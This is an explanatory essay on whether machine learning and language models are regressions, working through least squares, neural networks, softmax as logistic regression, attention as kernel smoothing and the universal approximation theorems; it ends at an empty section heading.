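# Are machine learning models regressions, and can a regression understand?

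## What are regression and function approximation?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A computer adjusts these numbers until the function's outputs are close to the outputs recorded in a set of data. Statisticians have done much the same with lines and curves for two centuries, and they call it regression. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are also functions of this kind, fitted to enormous amounts of text. Some people hold that a fitted function only predicts, so it is a mistake to say that it understands anything. Others answer that predicting some things well may require understanding, or that the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. These positions are hard to judge without knowing what fitting a function involves.

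### Fitting a line

Regression uses pairs of numbers, an input x and an output y, to find a function that predicts y from x. The method goes back to Gauss and Legendre in the early 1800s, but the name came later. *Regression*, a textbook chapter (Shalizi, 2024), traces the name to nineteenth-century studies of parents and children. Tall parents had tall children, but not quite as tall, and researchers called this drift back to the average "regression towards the mean". The line relating the two heights became known as the regression line, which gave the method its name.

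No straight line passes through all three of the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5). A line has two parameters, an intercept and a slope. For any choice of the two, the residual at each point is the difference between the recorded y and the line's value. The method of least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

Here the average x is 2 and the average y is 10/3. The x values differ from their average by −1, 0 and 1, and the y values differ from theirs by −4/3, −1/3 and 5/3. The products of the paired differences add up to 3, and the squares of the x differences add up to 2. The slope is the first sum divided by the second, 3/2 = 1.5. The least-squares line always passes through the point of averages, so the intercept is 10/3 − 1.5 × 2 = 1/3.

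| x | recorded y | value of the line | residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.83 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.33 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.83 | 0.17 |

The squared residuals add up to 1/6. A line with the same slope but an intercept of 1/2 passes through the first and last points and misses the middle one by 1/2. Its squared residuals add up to 1/4, so it is the worse line by this measure. A total like this is called the model's loss. It measures how far the model is from the data, and fitting makes it small.

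Squaring the errors may look arbitrary, but it settles what the ideal prediction is. Suppose that at some x the output is 6 half the time and 8 the other half. Guessing 6 gives an average squared error of 2. Guessing 7, which is never right, gives 1. Shalizi derives the general rule. For any guess m,

E[(Y − m)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − m)²

where E stands for the average and Var(Y) for the scatter of Y around its own average. No guess can change the scatter. The other term vanishes when m equals the average of Y. The same argument works separately at every x, so the best possible prediction function is the conditional average, E[Y | X = x]: the average output among all cases with that input. (A different loss has a different ideal. With absolute errors it is the median.) If the output can only be 0 or 1, say a patient survives or dies, the conditional average is simply the probability of a 1,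 which is why the word regression also covers models whose outputs are probabilities.

The derivation does not require X to cause Y. As Shalizi points out, it works for predicting effects from causes or causes from effects, and also when there is no causal link.

In practice, we have only examples, not the conditional average itself. If the input takes just a few values, we can average the outputs at each value and store the results in a lookup table. That fails for an input such as height measured to fractions of a millimetre, because the same value rarely occurs twice. To fill the gaps, we choose a family of functions and search it for the one closest to the target. This is function approximation, and regression is function approximation in which we see the target only through noisy samples. The choice of family determines how the function behaves between the data points (interpolation)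 and beyond them (extrapolation). The line above gives 4.08 at x = 2.5 and 15.33 at x = 10, and the three data points support the first prediction much better than the second.

The family of functions that predicts best need not contain the true one. Shalizi simulates 20 observations from the curve 1 + 0.01 sin(100x), with noise much larger than the curve's variation. He then fits a constant, which has the wrong form, and a sine curve, which has the right one. On new data the constant's typical error is slightly lower, 0.54 against 0.55, because estimating the sine curve's extra parameter from so few noisy points adds more error than the correct form removes. Shalizi says that one can predict while misunderstanding, but that it is hard to see how one could understand and be unable to predict.

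### From lines to neural networks

"Linear" has two senses here that are easy to confuse. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, uses data on 164 male doctors who took a cholesterol-lowering drug, and predicts the fall in a doctor's cholesterol from the share of the intended dose that he took. His model is a cubic:

β₀ + β₁x + β₂x² + β₃x³

The graph is a curve, so the model is nonlinear in its input. But the model is linear in its parameters, because each one only multiplies a quantity known in advance and the products are added together. Least squares can therefore solve for the parameters directly, as it did for the line. The curve ax/(b + x), which biochemists use for the speed of enzyme reactions, is not linear in its parameters, because b is in the denominator. There is generally no formula for the best values of such parameters, so we have to search for them by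 successive improvements. The search can get stuck at values that are better than all their neighbours but not the best overall.

Neural networks are nonlinear in both senses. A network alternates weighted sums with simple nonlinear steps. With p inputs and one "hidden" layer of q units between input and output, the formula is

f(x) = c + v₁ g(b₁ + w₁·x) + … + v_q g(b_q + w_q·x)

Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, written w·x, adds a constant b, and applies the nonlinear function g. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' results, plus another constant. With p inputs, each unit has p input weights, one constant and one output weight, so a network with q units has (p + 2)q + 1 parameters. *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection* (2022) uses this count when it treats such networks as an alternative to other nonlinear regressions.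 In a deeper network, the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next.

Without the function g, any number of layers would collapse into one linear model, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. *Neural Networks as Linear Regression* (2026) introduces statisticians to neural networks through one that corresponds to linear regression.

A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Two such units are enough to compute the absolute value of x exactly:

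|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

At x = 3 the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 0; at x = −3 the outputs are swapped. No straight line fits the absolute value function closely. The least-squares line fitted to its values at −1, 0 and 1 is flat, at height 2/3. Each ReLU unit adds a bend, and a network with enough bends can follow very complicated curves. A later section covers the theorems on what such networks can approximate.

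The network becomes a regression in the statistician's full sense when we add an assumption about noise. *Predicting First Passage Percolation Shapes Using Neural Networks* (2020) defines a "neural network regression model" as a class of probability distributions in which a neural network determines the mean of each observation. The network replaces the line used in linear regression, but the task of fitting it is the same.

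### Training, overfitting and generalisation

Because no formula gives the best parameters of a network, its makers search for them by gradient descent. Fitting a line doesn't require this method, since a formula exists, but the three points from before can illustrate it. Suppose the intercept and slope both start at zero. The line is then 0 everywhere, the residuals are 2, 3 and 5, and the loss is 4 + 9 + 25 = 38. By calculus, the loss changes at a rate of −20 as the intercept rises and −46 as the slope rises. Both rates are negative, so raising either parameter slightly lowers the loss. Gradient descent multiplies each rate by a small step size, say 0.01, and subtracts the result from its parameter. The intercept becomes 0.2 and the slope 0.46, and the loss drops to about 17. Repeating this many times brings the intercept to 1/3 and the slope to 1.5.

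The procedure is the same for a network, but with more parameters. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the rates of change together, working from the output layer back to the input. The usual variant of the procedure, stochastic gradient descent, uses only a small random sample of examples at each step, so each step takes little computation. When people say a model is "learning", they mean this repeated adjustment.

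A model can have a low loss on its training data and still predict new data poorly. The parabola 2 − 0.5x + 0.5x² passes through all three points, so its residuals are all zero. At x = 10 it gives 47, where the line gave 15.33. If the points contain noise, part of the parabola's curve comes from that noise. A model overfits when it matches accidents in its training data that new data will not repeat, and it generalises when it does well on cases outside that data. Families with more parameters relative to the data overfit more easily, though the relation is looser than textbooks once suggested. Efron trained a prediction algorithm called boosting until it made no errors on its training data, then kept training it and saw some further improvement on new cases.

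The standard check is to fit the model on a training set and measure its errors on a test set that was not used in the fitting. Efron shows that this check is powerful but can mislead, depending on how the data are split. He had the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 of them with prostate cancer. He split the men at random into two halves and used one half to fit a random forest, a method that combines the votes of hundreds of small decision trees. It misclassified one of the 51 men in the other half, an error rate of 2%. When he instead trained on the men with low identification numbers and tested on those with high numbers, the error rate rose to 24%.

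Efron suspects that the study enrolled the men roughly in numerical order and that its methods shifted a little along the way. A random split mixes early and late cases, so every test case has training cases close to it, and the test measures interpolation. The split by number requires something closer to extrapolation. To check that this could explain the effect, he built an artificial dataset in which each gene is informative for only 30 days at a time. The error rate was 19% with a random split, but about 45%, little better than chance, when all the test cases came from the final days. So a test score is evidence of how well a model will do on new cases that resemble the test set, but not necessarily on others.

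### The statisticians' reading of neural networks

When neural networks became fashionable around 1990, many of their promoters described them in terms of brains. Statisticians recognised the formulas. In *Neural Networks and Statistical Models*, Sarle (1994) wrote that multilayer perceptrons, the layered networks described above, were "nothing more than nonlinear regression and discriminant models" that standard statistical software could fit. (A discriminant model assigns cases to classes.) He translated one field's jargon into the other's and complained that network researchers kept reinventing methods that statisticians had known for decades.

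Cheng and Titterington (1994), in *Neural Networks*, reviewed the same links at length. They tied perceptrons to regression and discriminant analysis, and networks that train on data without recorded answers to cluster analysis, which sorts cases into groups by similarity. Ripley (1994), in *Neural Networks and Related Methods for Classification*, likewise placed networks within a class of flexible nonlinear regression methods. Sarle listed a few kinds of network with no precise statistical equivalent, but nobody in this literature disputes the match for the layered networks that matter here. Efron still calls neural networks "essentially elaborate logistic regression programs", logistic regression being the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes.

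Sarle also wrote that networks made predictions that were "sometimes surprisingly accurate", but that many statistical methods did too, and that this did not make them intelligent in the usual sense of the word. We can show that a perceptron is a nonlinear regression by comparing their formulas, but the claim about intelligence depends on what accurate prediction requires, and Sarle did not argue for it. He also had small networks in mind, with at most a few thousand units.

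The more interesting doubts of the time concerned generalisation. In *Comment*, a reply printed with Cheng and Titterington's review, Bienenstock and Geman (1994) agreed that a two-layer perceptron is just a particular nonlinear regression and asked what it could be expected to find in data. They noted that networks did hardly better on handwritten digits than nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the answers of the most similar stored examples. They described generalisation on this task as "mostly a matter of interpolation". For harder problems, such as recognising objects under any lighting and from any angle, they thought people would have to design the right representation by hand, since learning it from examples was "nearly impossible with realistic training sets".

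That forecast has not held up. By 2020 Efron listed facial recognition and machine translation among the spectacular successes of algorithms fitted to data. Realistic training sets had grown beyond anything statisticians worked with in 1994. *The big deal about neural networks* (2016) reprints a passage from Efron and Trevor Hastie's textbook, in which they recall their colleagues' knee-jerk response to neural networks, "What's the big deal?" The colleagues saw them as only another nonlinear model. Efron and Hastie allow that this description may be true, but add that networks solved problems on a scale far beyond what statisticians were used to.

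### Reading the coefficients

Statisticians and the makers of neural networks still tend to use their regressions differently. Leo Breiman, in the comment after Bienenstock and Geman's, described this as a difference of culture. Colleagues ask a statistician "what's your data model?" and a neural network practitioner "what's your accuracy?"

Statisticians are interested in a regression's parameters. One of Efron's examples is a logistic regression on 812 very sick newborns, 207 of whom died. It estimates the probability of death from eleven measurements and gets 18% of the cases wrong. Doctors can also read its coefficients. The coefficient for the Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition, is −0.58 on a standardised scale, so a baby whose score is one standard deviation higher has about 0.56 times the odds of dying, if the other ten measurements are equal. Six of the eleven coefficients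 differ from zero by more than chance would readily explain. Data from a second year gave broadly similar values, which is some evidence that the coefficients describe something lasting about sick newborns.

The random forest for prostate cancer ranks genes by importance, but that ranking can't be read in the same way. When Efron deleted the top gene and refitted, the error count went from one to zero. He then deleted all 348 genes that the original forest had used, and the new forest used 364 others and again made no errors. When he deleted those as well, it made one error. A great many genes carry a little information about the disease, and almost any large collection of them is enough for prediction. The forest predicts accurately, at least on a random split, but its accuracy doesn't show which genes matter. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) make the same distinction for economists in *Machine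 Learning*, where they write that machine learning "solves a different problem". It aims to predict the output, whereas much of economics aims to estimate the coefficients.

In a neural network the individual parameters are harder still to read. *From Risk Prediction to Risk Factors Interpretation* (2023), which compares networks with classical statistics for predicting dementia, gives one reason: every input is scattered across all the weighted sums, so no single number expresses what that input contributes. There is also a purely algebraic reason, visible in the network for |x|. Double the weights inside both ReLU units and halve the weights outside:

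½ ReLU(2x) + ½ ReLU(−2x) = |x|

The parameters are different, but the function is the same. Least squares gave exactly one slope for the three points, 1.5, and we can ask what that slope means. But it means nothing on its own that a weight in this network is 1 rather than 2. If a trained network contains anything worth calling knowledge of its subject, we have to look for it in what the units compute together.

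## In what sense is a language model a regression?

A language model takes a stretch of text as input and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Each training example comes from ordinary text, with everything up to some point as the input and the token that follows as the recorded output. A base model is trained only on such examples, so it is a regression in the same sense as Efron's model of newborn survival, with tens of thousands of possible outcomes instead of two. The model also has a component called attention, whose formula matches a regression method from 1964, though that match is looser.

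### From text to probabilities

The first step is to cut the text into tokens and give each one a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) uses the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. *The Simple Mathematics of Large Language Models* (Breeden, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at about 50,000 tokens, but some are larger, including the one in this example, which has a token numbered above 66,000.

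A lookup table of contexts fails for the same reason as a table of exact heights. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and almost none of them occur in any collection of text. So the model has to be a function that gives sensible probabilities for contexts that are not in its training data.

Token numbers are only labels, so the model replaces each one with a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. Breeden gives typical lengths from 768 to 16,384. The entries are parameters, and training tends to give similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar surroundings, such as "cat" and "dog". The model also needs information about each token's position, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same tokens.

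The vectors then pass through a stack of layers in a design called the transformer. Modern models have between 32 and 128 layers, by Breeden's account. In each layer, attention adds to each token's vector a weighted average of information from the tokens up to that point. A small network with one hidden layer, like those in the previous section, then adjusts each vector separately. The word "bank" starts with the same embedding in "river bank" as in a sentence about money, but the layers can move its vector towards the sense that fits the context.

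After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position, h, and compares it with another learned vector, u_v, for each token v in the vocabulary. The token's score is the weighted sum z_v = u_v·h, also called a dot product. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", the vocabulary has only three tokens, and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the scores add up to 11.107, and dividing each exponential by this total gives the token's probability. The last column is explained below.

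| token | score | exp(score) | probability | loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| floor | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| chair | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 2.41 |

As Breeden points out, this last step is multinomial logistic regression, the standard statistical model for an outcome with several categories. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their scores. For "mat" and "floor", this is ln(0.665/0.245) ≈ 1. For any tokens v and w, it is (u_v − u_w)·h, which is linear in h. With only two tokens, the model reduces to ordinary logistic regression, in which the log odds are a weighted sum of the inputs.

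A language model differs from the newborn example in its inputs. Doctors chose the eleven measurements before anyone fitted the regression. In a language model, the earlier layers compute the entries of h, and training adjusts those layers together with the final weights. The model is a logistic regression on features that it also learns, and most of its parameters are used to compute those features.

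To write text, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again. It can also multiply the scores by a constant before the softmax. A constant of 2 changes the three probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the program picks the most likely token more often. Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, counts the randomness of generated text among the reasons for treating these systems as statistical models. That randomness comes from the draw, since the fitted function gives the same probabilities each time it gets the same text.

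Statisticians call a regression of a sequence on its own past an autoregression. Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023) describes language models as nonlinear autoregressions. They are also Markov models of finite order, since their predictions depend only on text within a maximum context length.

This limit matters even for very simple sequences. Shalizi's example is a source of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. To predict it as well as possible, we only have to remember whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. If it is odd, the next symbol must be a 1. But a model that receives only the last thousand symbols cannot tell whether the number is odd or even when all thousand are 1s. A longer context makes such cases rarer but does not rule them out.

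### Fitting the probabilities

The loss for one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "floor" comes next, the loss is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. This loss is the cross-entropy, and minimizing it is the same as maximum likelihood, the usual statistical method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

The parameters with the lowest total loss also give the text the highest probability. The probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A token's loss is the negative logarithm of its probability, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If two successive tokens have probabilities 0.665 and 0.245, the pair has probability 0.163 and loss 0.41 + 1.41, about 1.8. Least squares is also a maximum-likelihood method if the noise around the line follows a normal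 distribution with constant spread.

A language model also has a counterpart to residuals. If we write the recorded outcome as 0 for "mat", 1 for "floor" and 0 for "chair", the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the recorded value, which gives 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. One step of gradient descent applied directly to the scores, with a step size of 1, changes them to 1.33, 1.76 and −0.09. The probability of "floor" rises to 0.55 and the loss falls to 0.60. In a real model the scores are not parameters, so backpropagation carries these differences back to the numbers that produced the scores.

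Squared error has the conditional average as its ideal prediction. For cross-entropy, the ideal is the full set of conditional probabilities. Suppose that after some context each of two tokens comes next half the time. A model that gives both a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. One that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20, because the cases where it is confidently wrong cost more than it gains in the others. In general, if p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's,

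average loss = H(p) + D(p, q)

where H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the next token really is, and D(p, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Training can reduce only the second term, just as no guess could reduce the scatter of Y in the squared-error formula.

### Is this classification instead?

Machine learning courses often reserve "regression" for predicting quantities and use "classification" for predicting categories. A language model predicts tokens, which are categories, so by this usage it is a classifier rather than a regression.

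The distinction affects how one builds the model. Suppose we fitted the token numbers themselves by least squares. If the next token were number 359 half the time and number 66291 the other half, the best prediction would be 33325, the number of an unrelated token. Language models instead have a separate output for each token, and the recorded value of that output is 1 if the token comes next and 0 if it does not.

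As before, the conditional average of such an output is a probability, so the model is still estimating conditional averages, one for each token. *Attention-Based Estimation of the Individual Treatment Benefit Probability under Dose Variation* (2026) similarly uses a weighted average of zeros and ones to estimate the probability that a treatment helps a patient. We could also train a language model with squared error on these outputs, and the ideal probabilities would be the same, although cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

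Classification in the narrow sense happens only when a program picks a single token. Statisticians have long called the function that supplies the probabilities a logistic regression, and it computes the same thing whichever name we use.

### Images, sound and groups

The same description covers models that handle more than text. Keller and Eisenmann note that many current language models also process images, audio or video by converting them into tokens. The prediction task is then the same as for words.

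Many image generators use a different method, diffusion, which is regression of the least-squares kind. To make a training example, a program takes an image, draws a random number ε for each pixel value, and mixes the two:

noisy image = a × image + b × ε

The constants a and b set the amount of noise. The network takes the noisy image and the noise level and estimates the noise, ε. Because the program sampled ε itself, it can compute the loss as the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise.

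The ideal output is therefore the average noise among all the ways that noisy image could have arisen. For example, each image could be a single pixel, −1 (black) or +1 (white) equally often, with noise added from a standard normal distribution. If the result is 0.5, the noise was either −0.5 on a white pixel or 1.5 on a black one. Smaller noise is more common, so the pixel was white with probability 0.73. The average noise is 0.73 × (−0.5) + 0.27 × 1.5, or about 0.04. Subtracting it leaves 0.46, a grey that none of the original images contain.

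With real pictures, a single prediction of this kind gives a blur of many possible pictures. Diffusion generators therefore start from pure noise and apply the fitted function repeatedly, removing a little noise at each step.

Clustering fits the word "regression" badly. Given the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10 and told to form two groups, the common k-means algorithm puts 1 with 2 and 9 with 10, because this makes the squared distances to the group averages, 1.5 and 9.5, as small as possible. There is a loss, but no recorded output. We could say that the group predicts the number, but the algorithm invented the groups. Language models differ here even though engineers often call their training "unsupervised". No person labels the examples, but each one has a recorded answer, the next token. (Chatbots also go through reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of recorded answers and which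 a later section covers.)

### Attention as kernel smoothing

So far the regression has been the model as a whole. To see the one inside attention, start with the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the output of the most similar recorded input. Averaging the outputs of the few nearest inputs is steadier, but it treats a very close neighbour like a more distant one. In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed averaging all the outputs, with weights that depend on similarity:

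prediction at x = Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) / Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x)

The function K, called the kernel, is larger for more similar inputs. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. This method is called Nadaraya–Watson regression, or kernel smoothing.

We can apply a kernel smoother to the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5) from the previous section, with the kernel exp(−(xᵢ − x)²). At x = 2.5 the kernel values are 0.105, 0.779 and 0.779, which give weights of 0.063, 0.468 and 0.468. The prediction is 0.063 × 2 + 0.468 × 3 + 0.468 × 5, or about 3.87, close to the least-squares line's 4.08. At x = 10 nearly all the weight falls on the nearest point, so the prediction is about 5, compared with 15.33 from the line. A weighted average can't leave the range of the recorded outputs, so a kernel smoother can interpolate between points but can't continue a trend beyond them.

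Attention uses the same formula. The model multiplies token vectors by three learned matrices to get three new kinds of vector. The position whose vector is being updated supplies a query, q. That position and every earlier one supply a key, kᵢ, and a value, vᵢ. The output is

Σᵢ vᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

where d is the length of the keys. If we read the keys as the recorded inputs, the values as the recorded outputs and the query as the new input, this is the Nadaraya–Watson formula with an exponential kernel. Suppose the scaled dot products for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, because this is the softmax calculation from before. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, the output is about 14.2. Real values are vectors, and the formula averages them entry by entry.

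Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, appear to have been the first to publish this reading of attention. Shalizi worked it out independently in 2023 and later credited them. He had read the original transformer paper several times and could follow the mathematics, but he did not understand what attention was for until he recognised it as a kernel smoother.

Attention smooths over the tokens in the current text, not the training set. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) illustrates this with a text that contains the phrase "Hakuna Matata" and later repeats "Hakuna". If the model stores "Matata" as a value under a key for "Hakuna", the second "Hakuna" can retrieve it, even if the phrase never occurred in training. So regression happens at two stages. Training fits the matrices to a huge collection of text. The matrices then stay fixed, and each attention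 step smooths over the text the model has just received.

### Where the match is loose

A kernel ought to be largest when its two inputs are equal, but the exponential of a dot product need not be. Take a query of 1 and keys of 1 and 3. The products are 1 and 3, so the distant key gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the exact match. The problem disappears if all queries and keys have length 1. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, use the identity

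½‖kᵢ − q‖² = 1 − kᵢ·q

which holds for such vectors. A larger dot product then always means a smaller distance, and attention becomes exactly kernel regression with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) kernel. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that attention needs this kind of normalisation to be a proper regression of this type. Some large models include it, but the original transformer did not.

The similarity measure is also learned. In classical kernel smoothing, the analyst picks a distance between inputs and perhaps tunes its width. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) stresses that attention instead learns its measure from the outputs it has to predict. Because queries and keys have separate matrices, the measure can also be asymmetric, so "cat" may matter more to "sat" than "sat" does to "cat". It therefore may not meet strict definitions of a kernel, which require symmetry.

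Tsai and colleagues tested how much this matters by training small transformers to translate from German to English and to predict Wikipedia text. They tried several similarity functions, with either separate matrices for queries and keys or one shared matrix, which makes the measure symmetric. BLEU measures overlap with human translations (higher is better). Perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy (lower is better), so a perplexity of 24 corresponds to a loss of about 3.18.

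| similarity function | BLEU, separate | BLEU, shared | perplexity, separate | perplexity, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exponential (standard) | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |
| squared dot product | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| plain dot product | failed | failed | failed | failed |

Symmetry made little difference, and the Gaussian kernel from statistics did about as well as the standard choice. Training failed with the plain dot product, which Tsai and colleagues attribute to its negative values, since a kernel smoother doesn't allow them. Each figure comes from the best of five runs, so gaps of a few tenths mean little. The models were small by current standards, but the results suggest that, at least at this size, attention works for much the same reasons as a kernel smoother.

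A transformer layer also runs many attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. Breeden gives a usual range of 12 to 96 heads. Each head computes a weighted average, but the layer combines these averages with learned coefficients that can be negative. Czyż (2024), in *From kernel regression to the transformer*, fitted a four-headed kernel regression to 150 noisy points and got coefficients of 1.09, −0.36, −0.24 and 0.10. A combination like this can produce values outside the range of the recorded outputs, which a single smoother cannot. Shalizi writes that he isn't sure why several heads work better than one.

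The biggest departure from kernel smoothing is the stacking of layers. Only the first layer computes its keys and values directly from the tokens' embeddings. Later layers compute them from vectors that earlier attention steps and small networks have already changed. In the "Hakuna" example, the second "Hakuna" can retrieve "Matata" only if the key at "Matata" carries the information that "Hakuna" came just before it, and an earlier layer has to put that information there. Santos and colleagues therefore experiment on Memory Mosaics, an alternative design in which each stored value includes information about the following token. They describe that design as an explicit Nadaraya–Watson estimator, "unlike vanilla transformers". In a standard transformer, each head applies the smoothing formula, but the function from text to probabilities composes many such steps with other nonlinear ones, and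 no single kernel smoother describes it.

### "Just" kernel smoothing

Shalizi titles one section of his notebook "It's Just Kernel Smoothing" vs. "You Can Do That with Just Kernel Smoothing!?!" He dislikes the name "attention", since human attention is selective while the formula gives every available token some weight. But he says that its match with kernel smoothing, an old method, doesn't make the engineering less impressive. Many able researchers worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything like what language models do. He finds this humbling, and wonders what else statisticians are missing about tools they think they understand. A similar heading concerns Markov models, which students can program in a first course but which had never before produced comparable text.

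Efron and Hastie's unimpressed colleagues had the first of these reactions. A later section discusses whether "just" supports any conclusion about understanding, but the formulas already show how little we learn about a model from the label "regression". A transformer with random numbers in its matrices computes the same kind of weighted averages, and ends in the same multinomial logistic regression, as one trained on trillions of tokens, but it produces gibberish. The two differ only in the values of their parameters, which determine the function each one computes out of all those the architecture allows.

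## What do the approximation theorems prove?

The universal approximation theorems prove that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, if it has enough units and suitable parameters and the inputs stay within a bounded region. Polynomials and lookup tables have the same property, so the theorems alone can't explain why neural networks work so well, although people often cite them as the explanation.

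### The theorem

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered inputs made of n numbers between 0 and 1, which together form the unit cube. His function g is sigmoidal: it approaches 1 for large positive inputs and 0 for large negative ones. Take any continuous function f on the cube, meaning one without jumps, and any error ε above zero, however small. Cybenko proved that there is a network

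G(x) = v₁ g(b₁ + w₁·x) + … + v_q g(b_q + w_q·x)

for which |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point of the cube. He put no limit on the number of units, q, or on the size of the weights.

*Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) gives a different proof of a similar theorem. Its g can be any function that rises from 0 to 1 without falling, even if it jumps. The result also covers target functions with jumps, as long as we accept a small probability of a large error.

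ReLU grows without limit, so it isn't sigmoidal. But ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, so a pair of ReLU units can serve as a sigmoidal unit. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed that, leaving aside some badly behaved choices of g, the theorem holds if and only if g is not a polynomial.

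A polynomial g fails because adding units doesn't raise its degree. If g(x) = x², for example, every unit computes a quadratic, and a sum of quadratics is at most quadratic. If g is smooth and isn't a polynomial, we can subtract two units whose weights differ slightly and divide by the difference in weights. This approximates the derivative of g(wx + b) with respect to w, which is x g′(wx + b). Repeating the step gives x² g″(wx + b), and so on. At w = 0 these are multiples of x, x² and higher powers, from which we can build any polynomial. Weierstrass proved that polynomials can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region.

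The constants b matter too. Leshno and colleagues point out that sums of sin(wx), with no constant inside, always take opposite values at x and −x, so these sums can't approximate cos x, which takes the same value at both.

### A proof with ReLU units

For ReLU we can build the approximation directly. Three units make a tent:

T(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

This tent-shaped function is 1 at x = 0, falls in straight lines to 0 at x = −1 and x = 1, and is 0 beyond them. We can move the tent, narrow it or change its height by changing the weights.

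A network can approximate x² between 0 and 1 by adding tent-shaped functions centred at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each tent is as high as x² at its centre and falls to zero at the neighbouring centres. Their sum joins the five points of the curve with straight lines. The error is largest halfway between neighbouring centres. At 0.375, for example, the network gives 0.156 and the true value is 0.141. Halving the spacing cuts the largest error to a quarter, from 0.016 to 0.004. The same method works for any continuous function of one input, because the function hardly changes between centres that are close enough together.

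With several inputs, we can use the fact that a unit receives a weighted sum. A product of two inputs, for example, equals

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

Each square depends on a single weighted sum, so tents can approximate it as before. Every polynomial can similarly be written as a sum of functions that each depend on one weighted sum. By Weierstrass's theorem, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, so tents can too.

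### What the theorem leaves out

Cybenko wrote that his proof shows only that a suitable network exists. He strongly suspected that the great majority of approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". If we divide each input's range into ten steps, a function of two inputs needs 100 cells, and a function of the 784 pixels in a small image needs 10⁷⁸⁴. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right parameters. Hornik and colleagues attributed failures in practice to inadequate training, too few units, or inputs that do not determine the output. The theorem bounds the network's error only inside the chosen region and places no limit on it elsewhere.

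Universality is also common. *Perceptrons, past and present* (Dreyfus, Personnaz and Toulouse) lists polynomials, wavelets and radial basis functions among other universal approximators. A lookup table is also one. It divides the cube into cells so small that f hardly varies within any of them, and stores one value of f for each cell. We can make the table as accurate as we like, but we need an example from every cell to fill it in, and it has no information about a cell we haven't seen.

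The proof of the theorem for transformers closely resembles this table. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) showed that transformers with trainable position information can approximate any continuous function from sequences of vectors to sequences of vectors on a bounded region. Their attention covers the whole sequence, whereas a language model's covers only the text so far. Each layer needs only two attention heads of size 1 and four hidden units.

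The construction has three stages:

1. The small networks inside the layers round every input number down to a grid, which divides the space of possible inputs into cubes.
2. Attention gives each token a number that depends on the entire sequence. The word "I" gets one number in "I am happy" and another in "I am Bob".
3. The small networks map each of these numbers to the output for that cube.

The number of layers grows with the number of cubes. For ten tokens with 768 numbers each and a grid step of 0.1, there are 10⁷⁶⁸⁰ cubes. Yun and colleagues show that, if we know only that the function is continuous, no construction of this kind can avoid such growth. They also measure error as an average over all inputs, so the approximation can be far off in small regions. The theorem rules out the objection that a transformer's architecture is too restricted to represent the function we want. But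 it gives no reason to think that a transformer of practical size can represent it, or that it would compute anything better than a table.

### How many units are enough?

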